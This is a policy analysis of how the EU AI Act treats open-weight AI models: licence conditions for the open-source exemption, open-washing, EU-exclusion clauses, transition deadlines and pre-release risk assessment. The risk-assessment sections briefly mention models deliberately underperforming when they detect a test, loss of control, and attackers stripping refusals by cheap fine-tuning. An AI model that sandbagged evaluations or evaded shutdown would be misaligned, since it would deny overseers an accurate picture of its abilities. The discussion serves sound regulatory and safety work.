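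If paragraph 84 holds, it is hard to decide which uses a licence can ban. A clause against making chemical weapons or attacking power grids should be allowed. A clause against use by the developer's competitors would not be, because it excludes a category of users for reasons unrelated to safety. Bans on legal pornography or political campaigning are harder to judge. The developer would need to identify a significant risk to safety, security or rights, and a risk to its own reputation would not count. An acceptable-use policy that the developer can change at any time is also hard to reconcile with the requirement for specific terms.

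Developers usually require anyone who passes on a modified model to keep the safety clause, because the clause achieves little if it binds only the first user. Under paragraph 82, however, recipients should be able to choose other terms, subject to the restrictions that paragraph 80 allows, and paragraph 82 doesn't mention paragraph 84. A developer could argue that keeping the clause counts as distribution on comparable terms. That seems reasonable, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

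### When does making money end the exemption?

Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, in the preamble, a component does not benefit from the open-source exceptions if its provider charges for it or "otherwise" monetises it, including through technical support or other related services. Read literally, this would deny the exemption to a developer that sells optional support contracts, which is how many open-source software companies make money. The April 2025 draft came close to that reading by stating that the model "along with its associated services" should be free.

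The final guidelines are less strict and allow optional paid services as long as the model remains free to use.

| Arrangement | Does it count as monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Free academic use, but payment for commercial or large-scale use | Yes |
| Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get the model | Yes |
| The model will not work, or nobody can access it, without a paid service | Yes |
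| The model is available only on the provider's own platform, which charges for access or shows paid advertisements | Yes |
| Access depends on personal data that the provider uses for anything other than the model's security | Yes |
| Optional paid support, tools, update systems or plug-ins | No |
| A paid premium version with advanced features, alongside the free model | No |
| Free download from an open repository | No |

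A developer that publishes weights and also sells API access should therefore qualify, because customers who don't want to pay can run the model themselves. That no longer holds if the published files are incomplete, for instance if the model needs a component that only paying customers receive. Offering a premium version does not affect the free model's exemption, but the premium version is not exempt if it is closed.

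The Commission's guidelines are stricter on personal data than the Act's preamble. Under Recital 103, a developer can keep the exemption if it uses personal data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The guidelines mention only security, and they rule out any commercial or financial gain. This affects "gated" downloads, where a repository such as Hugging Face asks users for contact details before releasing the files. A developer can keep the exemption if it uses those details only to verify users for security reasons, but not if it adds them to a marketing list.

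Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation. EU law defines a microenterprise as a business with fewer than ten staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €2 million. This exception will rarely affect whether a large model is exempt, since both parties must be that small.

### What the developer has to publish

A model with a permissive licence and public weights doesn't qualify unless the developer also explains how to use it. The European Commission expects the weights, architecture and usage information to be clear and specific enough for others to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also cover what people need to build the model into an AI system, such as instructions, infrastructure, tools and, where relevant, suitable settings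 for the intended uses.

Much of this overlaps with the documentation that Article 53(1)(b) requires other providers to give to product builders, so an exempt provider still has to write much of it but can publish it once for everyone. The exemption saves more work by removing the duty to prepare a technical file for the authorities.

Developers can qualify without publishing training data or training code, because Article 53(2) doesn't include either in its list of what must be public.

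### Six licences under the tests

The guidelines don't name any licences, so the results below come from comparing the licence texts with the Commission's tests. Several well-known open-weight models fall below the compute threshold for presuming systemic risk. By the same calculation as for DeepSeek-V3, pre-training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, 3 × 10^24 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 2.3 × 10^24 for the largest version of Google's Gemma 3. Unless the Commission designates these models as posing systemic risk, their licences largely determine how much documentation their providers must provide.

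| Licence | Conditions that matter | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Keep the copyright and permission notices | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 (OpenAI's gpt-oss models) | Keep notices and mark changed files; patent rights end for users who sue over patents in the work | Yes |
| Llama 4 Community License (April 2025) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; long list of banned uses | No |
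| Gemma Terms of Use (Gemma 3) | List of banned uses that everyone must pass on; Google reserves the right to restrict use | Probably not |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2, July 2025) | Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2" | Probably |
| Mistral Research License (Mistral Large 2) | Research and non-commercial use only | No |

The MIT licence clearly qualifies. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the software, on the sole condition that they include the licence's notice. Apache 2.0 has a similar effect and should also qualify, although its patent clause isn't strictly a rule about attribution or distribution. That clause withdraws the patent licence from a user who claims in court that the work infringes a patent. Excluding one of the most widely used open-source licences on this ground would be an unreasonable reading of the guidelines, and paragraph 84 allows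 for such licences to contain "various terms and conditions".

The user threshold alone disqualifies Meta's licence. It requires licensees with more than 700 million monthly active users to obtain another licence, which almost exactly matches the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. Meta measures the threshold at the model's release date, so a start-up that grows past it later doesn't need permission, but the restriction still applies to companies that were already above it. The licence's use policy also withholds rights in the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with access for "anyone interested".

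The Gemma terms are harder to classify because they have no user threshold and allow commercial use. Paragraph 84 could permit Google's ban on dangerous and illegal activities, but Google also bans sexually explicit content made for gratification, much of which is lawful and poses no significant risk to public safety. Google also reserves the right to restrict use, "remotely or otherwise", when it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. That conflicts with paragraph 80, under which a provider guarantees that it won't use its intellectual property rights to restrict use. Google would have a much better case for the exemption with a shorter list of clearly dangerous uses.

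Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the model's name in their user interface. This condition depends on scale, so it seems to fall within the Commission's list of disqualifying terms. But the licence probably still qualifies, because the condition only requires attribution, which paragraph 80 allows, and companies above the threshold can keep using the model without paying or asking permission. However, a prominent label in a consumer app is arguably a heavier demand than a copyright notice in a file.

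Models released under the Mistral Research License do not qualify, for two reasons. The licence limits use to research, and it requires commercial users to get a separate licence from Mistral, which the Commission treats as monetisation. Mistral has released other models under Apache 2.0, and those can qualify. The exemption depends on the terms of each release, so one company can have both exempt and non-exempt models.

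A change of licence can affect whether a model qualifies. DeepSeek released the original DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which banned certain uses, and published an updated version under the MIT licence three months later. The original would have had to rely on paragraph 84 to qualify, but the updated version does not.

### What exempt developers still owe

Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these reservations, including by state-of-the-art technical means. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and use the AI Office's template.

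These two duties, which *Recital 104* expressly preserves for open-source models, substitute for publishing the training data. Legislators could have made publication a condition of the exemption but chose to require a summary. Requiring full publication would exclude many developers from the exemption, because large training sets usually contain copyrighted work and personal data that the developer has no right to republish. With only a summary, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own description of what it used.

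Foreign developers that qualify for the exemption no longer need an EU representative. According to the text of the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative must check that the provider has met its duties, keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's reasoned requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Without a representative, the AI Office has to deal directly with a company that may have no office or staff in Europe. The exemption saves small foreign developers money, but the AI Office loses a useful source of information about models it may later want to designate.

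### The dispute over "open source"

Well before the Act was final, open-source companies and non-profits urged legislators to define AI components clearly. Their position paper, hosted on the website of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, also asked for confirmation that people could develop open-source components together and post them in public repositories without coming under the Act. They got part of what they wanted, since Recital 103 confirms that using an open repository is not in itself monetisation. However, a developer that posts a general-purpose model in the course of a commercial activity is still a provider. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the exemptions but warns developers not to treat them as unlimited.

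The Act's articles do not define "free and open-source licence". Two months before the guidelines appeared, De Gregorio (2025) called the term ambiguous in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* and saw problems with both a strict and a loose reading. On a strict reading, most open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, would not qualify and would face the full systemic-risk duties, which might discourage developers from releasing them. On a loose reading, any model with public weights would qualify, and capable, risky models might escape scrutiny.

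De Gregorio was right about the ambiguity but overstated its consequences. If a model fails the licence test, its provider must supply more documentation and may need to appoint a representative. The safety duties do not depend on the licence, so they are the same whichever reading a court adopts.

De Gregorio based his strict reading on the definition of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. He described it as requiring developers to release their training data. Version 1.0 of the OSI's *Open Source AI Definition*, published in October 2024, requires somewhat less. Developers must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they can withhold data they cannot lawfully share. The definition still differs from the Commission's tests on several points.

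| Question | The Act and guidelines | OSI definition 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the weights be public? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the training code be public? | No | Yes |
| What must the developer disclose about training data? | A public summary, as a separate duty | Detailed information, including where to get data that is publicly available |
| Can the licence ban dangerous uses? | Yes, if the ban is specific and proportionate | No |
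| Can the developer charge for the model? | No | Yes |

DeepSeek-R1, for example, has an MIT licence that meets the Commission's licence test, but DeepSeek did not publish the full training code or the detailed information about the training data that the OSI requires. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with training code and data and meets both standards. Some free-software advocates consider even the OSI's definition too lax. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, objected that people can't properly study or rebuild a model without the training data itself.

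The Commission's approach suits an exemption from paperwork but works less well as a measure of openness. A provider can qualify while telling the public little about how it trained the model, and once exempt, it doesn't have to keep the documentation that would give the AI Office this information.

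## Can developers use the rules to avoid their duties?

A provider that uses a relief as lawmakers intended is not avoiding its duties, even if it saves money. EU courts intervene when someone abuses a rule, and the Court of Justice set out the test for abuse in *Emsland-Stärke* (2000). In that case, a German company exported starch products to Switzerland and brought them straight back to collect export refunds. Conduct is abusive if it defeats the rule's purpose despite formal compliance, and if the party intended to gain the benefit by artificially creating the conditions for it. That intention is hard to prove when a company chooses how to release a model, because it usually has commercial reasons too.

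Open-weight developers have five possible ways to reduce or postpone their duties, apart from keeping training compute below the systemic-risk threshold. Calling a model open source, or selling a better version alongside it, can reduce only their paperwork. Excluding the EU, relying on the 2027 deadline or claiming a research exclusion could also reduce or postpone their safety duties.

### Calling a restricted model open source

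"Open-washing" means presenting a model as open source when its licence is restrictive or its developer withholds material that openness requires. If a provider did this undetected with a model below the systemic-risk threshold, it would avoid the documentation work and, if based outside the EU, the cost of an EU representative, at least until the AI Office asked for the documents. Above the threshold, the provider gains nothing from open-washing, because systemic-risk models cannot use the open-source exemption. Constantin (2026) makes the same point about Meta's frontier models in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

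Meta has faced the most prominent accusations. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to clarify that models with restrictions like Llama's were not open source under the Act. Their letter, available as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), objected that Meta banned the use of Llama to train other AI systems and required highly successful businesses to negotiate a special licence. The first objection was out of date. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences have allowed such training since Llama 3.1, provided the new model's name begins with "Llama". In July 2025, the Commission accepted the second objection by listing user thresholds in its guidelines among the terms that disqualify a licence.

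Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, repeated a speculative theory that Meta used the term because of the Act's special rules for open-source models. The label could not have helped Llama 3.1 405B, because that model is far above the compute threshold, but it might have helped smaller Llama models. Meta describes the Llama licence as "bespoke commercial" on its FAQ page.

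Meta's latest large release, Muse Spark Open, probably gains nothing from the exemption either. It came out in October 2026 with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free. This implies that others must pay or ask permission, and either condition would disqualify the licence. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, nevertheless presents the model as taking advantage of the Act's exemptions.

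A model of this design reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Meta's announcement doesn't include a token count, but the exemption probably doesn't apply either way. It excludes models above the threshold whatever their licence, and this licence seems not to meet its conditions even if the model is below the threshold. Meta also calls the model "open-weight", so it is hard to accuse the company of mislabelling it.

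Critics often accuse any developer that publishes weights but withholds training data of "open-washing". DataEthics.eu cites a 2024 study in which Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse examined 45 generative AI systems and found that many were "open weight" at best. An opinion piece from EuroProspects reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data, and treats this as falling short of the Act's definition. However, the exemption does not require developers to publish training data, so a developer with a permissive licence can withhold the data and still use the exemption as lawmakers wrote it. The low disclosure rate may mean that some developers are breaching the separate duty to publish a training summary, though providers of older models have until August 2027 to produce one.

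### Giving away weights and selling something better

Under paragraph 88 of the guidelines, a free model keeps its exemption even if the provider also sells a premium version. The provider has less documentation to prepare for the free model, and that model can also attract customers for the paid one.

Meta used this kind of arrangement in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, a larger model that was proprietary at the time. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, called the licence truly open source but noted that Meta had released only the weights. Glimmer should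 qualify for the open-source exemption if it is below the systemic-risk line and Meta has published the necessary usage information.

There is little reason to think that Meta did this to avoid the Act. Fortune links Meta's return to open models to competition with other AI companies, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as reasons for keeping the strongest models closed, according to Kitson. The exemption also does little for Meta, which has an Irish subsidiary and must document its closed models anyway. Lawmakers wanted to encourage research and innovation, and a useful free model does that even if its developer earns money elsewhere. A release looks more like avoidance if the free version is little more than an advertisement, but the guidelines already deny the exemption to a model that people can't use without paying.

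The Commission's broad definition of a model could stop some of these arrangements from working. Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run is a single model. Suppose a developer publishes a free early version and then trains a premium version from the same run until total compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On a literal reading, the whole model then poses systemic risk, so the free version loses its exemption too.

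How this applies to distillation, which paragraph 23 mentions among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart, is less clear. If Glimmer counted as part of Muse Spark, it would share the larger model's classification. But a student model with its own pre-training run is more naturally a separate model. Otherwise, the Commission would have had little reason to leave the parent's training compute out of the student's total.

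### Excluding the EU by licence

A developer can gain much more by staying out of the EU market, because Chapter V imposes no duties on a model that nobody places there. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* grants no rights to the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, although they can use products that contain the models. Llama 3.2 had the same clause, and Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records a notice on Hugging Face that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

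Privacy law explains Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU better than the AI Act does. A Meta spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* reports that European regulators had told Meta that training on Facebook and Instagram data might break privacy law. The text-only Llama 3.1 remained available in the EU, even though Chapter V of the AI Act covers text models too. A company trying to escape its safety duties would have started by withholding Llama 3.1 405B.

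A clause excluding the EU doesn't always free the developer from its duties. Under paragraph 58 of the guidelines, a model first supplied outside the EU reaches the EU market when someone places a product containing it there. Paragraph 59 then makes the original developer the provider, unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in products intended for the EU market.

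| Situation | Who is the model's provider? |
|---|---|
| The licence is silent, and another company sells a product containing the model in the EU | The developer |
| The licence excludes EU-based licensees but lets others sell products in the EU | Probably the developer |
| The licence clearly excludes all distribution and use in the EU, but a company sells a product containing the model there anyway | The company selling the product |
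| The developer puts the model in its own product and offers that product in the EU | The developer |

Meta's clause fits the second row. According to Meta's FAQ, companies based outside the EU can sell products containing the multimodal models to European customers and can have their European staff work with those models. It is hard to call this a clear exclusion of use in the EU. If an American company puts Llama 4 into an app and sells the app in France, Meta probably remains the model's provider.

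A complete exclusion would have harsher effects on a European company. If the company built the model into a product anyway, it would become the provider and have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it had never seen. For a systemic-risk model, it would also have to meet the safety duties. The guidelines limit downstream modifiers' duties under Article 53 to their own changes, but they make no such allowance for a company that only integrates an excluded model. The company would probably also be breaching the developer's licence.

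Paragraph 59 leaves a gap for open-weight models because it applies if the developer clearly excluded the EU, whether or not the exclusion worked. A developer could publish a frontier model everywhere else, knowing that copies would reach Europe within hours, and argue that any European duties belonged to whoever built products with the model. The argument relies on non-binding guidelines, and a court might reject it if the developer encouraged European use or profited from it.

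Paragraph 79 makes the open-source exemption conditional on a licence not discriminating unfairly by country of origin. A licence that excludes Europeans fails this condition, but the paragraph does not forbid it. Losing the exemption makes no difference to a developer that has really left the EU market, since it has no duties to be exempt from. It matters for a partial exclusion like Meta's, where the developer can still be the provider, although Llama's user threshold already disqualifies its licence.

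The Act doesn't oblige companies to serve Europe, so a developer can withdraw completely if it accepts losing its business there. A developer that keeps its European business through partners, but uses a licence clause to move the duties to them, looks much more like it is avoiding those duties.

### Waiting until August 2027

Article 111(3) gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. For a systemic-risk model, this postpones the safety duties as well as the paperwork. The European Commission applies the deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, so updated versions built on the same pre-training run also get the extra time. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a provider's own modifications could create a new model under the consultation draft, but they never do under the final guidelines.

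| What the provider does | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Publishes a model in July 2025 and a heavily retrained version in 2026 | By August 2027 |
| Offers a model through an API in July 2025 and publishes its weights in 2026 | By August 2027, if only the first supply counts |
| Carries out a new large pre-training run and releases the result in 2026 | By release at the latest |

The API example is the most worrying for open-weight models, because a provider could publish the weights before it has to show that it has assessed the risks, and it can't undo the release.

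DeepSeek-V3.1 shows how an ordinary update can benefit from the deadline. DeepSeek trained the base version of its December 2024 model on roughly 840 billion more tokens and released the result on 21 August 2025, 19 days after the cut-off. Under the guidelines, it still counts as the 2024 model. The benefit is small because the model is below the systemic-risk threshold and has an MIT licence, so the deadline mainly postpones the duties to provide a copyright policy and training summary. The release is not evidence of avoidance, since developers routinely update existing models.

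There is a good case for a transition period, because providers of older models may lack records that nobody required when they trained them. The Commission does not expect them to retrain a model where that is impossible, or to recover data where doing so would be a disproportionate burden. They must use their copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify such gaps. Extending the relief to major new versions is harder to justify. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without a new pre-training run, so a 2026 version may pose risks that the 2025 version did not.

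A court could take a narrower view, since Recital 97 recognises that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one. If a developer rushed out a barely finished model in July 2025 solely to qualify for the deadline, a court might also find that it had abused the rules. Waiting is becoming less useful in practice, because less than eight months remain and a developer that keeps building on an old pre-training run may fall behind competitors with newer ones.

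### Claiming to be doing research

A frontier developer that qualified for either of the research exclusions in Article 2 would avoid the safety duties entirely. Article 2(6) covers purely scientific models and Article 2(8) covers work before a model reaches the market, so neither fits a public release well.

Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the exclusions are too narrow even for genuine researchers. In their view, Article 2(6) protects a team that uses a model for its own research, but not a team that places the model on the market by uploading it to a public repository. Article 2(8) no longer applies once the model is on the market. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish models and code so that others can check their results, but doing so could bring a university under the Act.

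That reading may be too strict for general-purpose models. Recital 109 says that people who develop models for scientific research or non-professional purposes don't have to comply with the provider duties, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. A recital can't override an article, but this one supports reading the exclusion to cover publication that is part of the research.

Researchers can also argue that their release is not commercial and so does not place the model on the market. Under the EU's *Blue Guide* to product rules, which the guidelines follow on this point, the test is whether supply takes place in a business context, judged by factors such as its regularity and the supplier's intentions. Non-profits can meet that test, so non-profit status alone does not make a release non-commercial. However, the Commission raised its indicative compute threshold for general-purpose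 models after deciding that its original examples included research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This suggests that the Commission has little interest in pursuing such groups.

A large AI company would struggle to use either argument. If it publishes weights to attract developers or promote paid services, the release is commercial even if it is free. A research-only licence like the one for Mistral Large 2 doesn't make the release non-commercial, and the developer loses the open-source exemption by using one.

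Corporate research labs and partnerships between universities and companies are harder to classify. Wernick and Meding want more legal certainty for researchers but accept that an overly generous reading of the research exemption would weaken the duties of companies. The words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) offer some protection against that, because a company that publishes a model as research and then builds it into a product will find it hard to argue that research was its only purpose.

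## What must be assessed before the weights are released?

A developer that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it places a systemic-risk model on the market, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as independent experts, divides the work into four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and repeats the process. It judges acceptability by criteria it wrote itself and sends its reasoning to the AI Office.

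Developers often offer a model through an API before they publish its weights. The first assessment then covers a hosted product, and its conclusion may depend on filters and account bans that don't apply to downloaded copies. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a developer to repeat the full assessment when a material change in a model's affordances (what its setting allows it to do) undermines the original conclusion. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must repeat the assessment beforehand. The Code doesn't specify whether publishing weights counts as such a change, but it almost certainly should. The Code lists release strategy as a source of risk, and signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

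### The safety framework

The safety framework is the developer's written policy for managing systemic risk across its models. It defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards the developer will need at each tier. It also covers how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, who in the company is responsible, and when the developer expects a model to pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework internally, in addition to meeting the deadlines tied to notification and release.

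A framework written for an API product may have only account monitoring and request filtering as safeguards at a certain tier, and neither can be applied to published weights. The simplest remedy is to decide in advance, for each tier, whether to publish weights. The framework must also set points during a model's life that trigger lighter tests. These can depend on user access, so publication is an obvious one to include.

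Companies have a lot of freedom in how they write their frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that published frameworks differ in their tiers, in how often developers test, and in the buffer they leave between test results and thresholds. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to these documents, records one company replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to high risk. That is a large change for open weights, because users can remove many of the mitigations, though it may be a modest one for a hosted model. The Code allows such revisions, but the signatory must explain each one in a changelog and keep the framework at the state of the art.

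### Which risks the developer must consider

Four risks are compulsory for every systemic-risk model:

- **CBRN:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
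- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, and Samwald and colleagues give child sexual abuse material as one example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic material of this kind. The developer of a frontier image model should therefore at least examine this risk. It could argue that the risk isn't systemic under the Act, because systemic risks must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and much weaker models already produce such images.

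The Code's list of risk sources includes two that bear directly on open weights, "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". It also includes the number, skill and motivation of people who might misuse the model. The Code treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if its effects are hard to reverse, or if a few people can cause disproportionate harm. A developer therefore has to include the decision to publish the weights in its risk assessment.

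Of the risks that signatories of the Code must assess, loss of control has the weakest link to openness. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that openness increases it. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. The risk still deserves serious attention because a developer couldn't shut down the copies of a published model that turned out to behave dangerously. The same fault could therefore do more damage than in a closed model, even if it were no more likely.

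### Scenarios and the people in them

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm might occur. Samwald and colleagues require testers to match the skills of the misuse actors in these scenarios, so the tests can be much less demanding if the scenario features an amateur with a laptop than if it features a well-funded group.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

| Actor | What they can do with published weights |
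|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and published jailbreaks |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune it fully and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Apply data, expertise and computing power comparable to the developer's own |

A developer can try to keep some of these people from using a hosted model, but all of them can download open weights. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which an ordinary user can then run without special skill. Even a scenario about an amateur should therefore assume that the amateur has the modified model.

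Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power. This is a fair point about a trillion-parameter model, but it becomes weaker if a cloud company rents out access to a modified copy or someone distils the model into a smaller one. A developer that relies on hardware costs to limit misuse should explain how long it expects them to remain a barrier.

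### Testing the model an attacker would have

Model evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Methods can range from question sets to studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Results must be accurate in the test setting, be a reliable guide to behaviour outside it, and be reproducible by others.

Evaluations must also reflect the model's full abilities, which elicitation is meant to bring out. A model may do badly on a test because it refuses, lacks the right tools or has too little time to reason. It may also underperform deliberately if it detects the test. Samwald and colleagues list ways to reduce these errors, including better prompts, more computing time, added tools and fine-tuning. Testers' elicitation must match what relevant misuse actors could do and how people are likely to use the model.

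An open-weight developer must include fine-tuning in its evaluation because all but the least skilled actors can fine-tune a model, whereas the developer of a closed model can sometimes argue that attackers will have only prompts to work with. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. The evaluation should also ignore rate limits, which slow down attackers using an API but not those who have downloaded the weights.

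Testers must also check how well the safeguards work, and do so more thoroughly the more the final decision depends on them. An open-weight developer that finds the risk acceptable even if every refusal fails has little need to prove how strong the refusals are, but one that relies on them has to show that they survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

The evaluation team needs technical skill, knowledge of the subject, enough time, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests for most risks and methods. The figure is indicative, so a simple benchmark could take less time and a laboratory study much more.

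### Evaluators from outside the company

The developer must also have independent external evaluators test the model. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and they need expertise in the risk and proper information security. Like the internal team, they are entitled to adequate access, information and time.

There are two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model (explained below). The second applies if the developer searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. This is separate from the 20 business days for testing, so doing one after the other takes about eight weeks. Without outside evaluators, the developer can proceed but must count their absence as extra uncertainty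 when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Publishing the weights doesn't count as external evaluation before release, even though it lets anyone test the model. A flaw that outsiders find in the first week will already be in every copy. The Code does accept a public download as a way of giving evaluators access for monitoring after release.

### Which safeguards still count after a download

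The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The table compares the value of the main safeguards listed by Samwald and colleagues in the two settings, based on technical findings collected by Casper and colleagues and by Tse and colleagues.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | In published weights |
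|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Helps | Probably the most durable option, but users can supply the missing information |
| Training the model to refuse | Stops many users, though not every jailbreak | Fine-tuning removes it cheaply |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Works while the developer runs the service | Anyone can switch it off |
| Staged access | The developer can widen or narrow access | Works only until the weights are public |
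| Safety tools for other companies | Helps | Helps careful companies but doesn't restrain attackers |

Filters therefore do little to reduce the assessed risk of an open release. They can still prevent accidents and deter casual misuse, which is a reason to publish them with the model, but a developer can't cite them as protection against a determined attacker.

Researchers have tried to make refusals and "unlearned" knowledge harder to restore. The developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other teams attack them. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome a defence that lasts for thousands of steps.

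Filtering the training data is more promising because it stops the model from learning the material. One group built a filter that used less than 1% of the model's training compute, although it discarded many harmless documents. But OpenAI's researchers found that a version of filtering did little for gpt-oss. A model without knowledge of biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user provides a textbook. Filtering may also be a poor fit for cyber offence, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

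The Code also lists initially withholding the weights as a safeguard. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Delaying publication gives the developer time to learn from real use, but it reduces the risk of releasing the weights only if the developer is willing to change its plans.

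### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The developer next estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It can express the result as a number, a range or a rating such as "moderate". The estimate is more uncertain for open weights than for the same model behind an API, because it has to cover people the developer will never observe, using modified versions that don't exist yet, for as long as copies remain in use.

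Samwald and colleagues do not set a maximum level of risk, though other industries do. The British nuclear industry, for example, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). AI developers have no comparable record of accidents, so they mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. The Code follows that practice for the four compulsory risks, requiring the developer to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

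The developer must then justify why its tiers keep each individual risk and the overall risk acceptable. This requirement should rule out vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to continue deployment "in a safe manner" without defining the phrase.

The decision must also include a safety margin, for three kinds of error. Each is larger for open weights:

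- **Later improvements.** Better tools and fine-tuning methods can make a published model more capable years after its assessment, and the developer can't restrict access in response.
- **Weak testing.** The evaluators may have missed abilities that a more persistent or better-funded team will find.
- **Failed safeguards.** The developer has to assume that someone will remove them.

The same model can therefore be acceptable behind an API and unacceptable as a download. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend lower capability thresholds for open release. They recommend publishing weights without restrictions only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and modified versions. For higher levels of risk they recommend staged or restricted access, and for the highest level, suspending the release. Neither their work nor the Code specifies how much lower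 the thresholds should be, so developers have to justify their own figure.

If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must keep the model off the market or restrict its availability, add safeguards, and assess it again. The Code's examples of restrictions include adjusting the licence and withdrawing the model. Because criminals can ignore a licence and withdrawal doesn't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, an open-weight developer has to judge correctly whether the risks are acceptable before publishing the weights.

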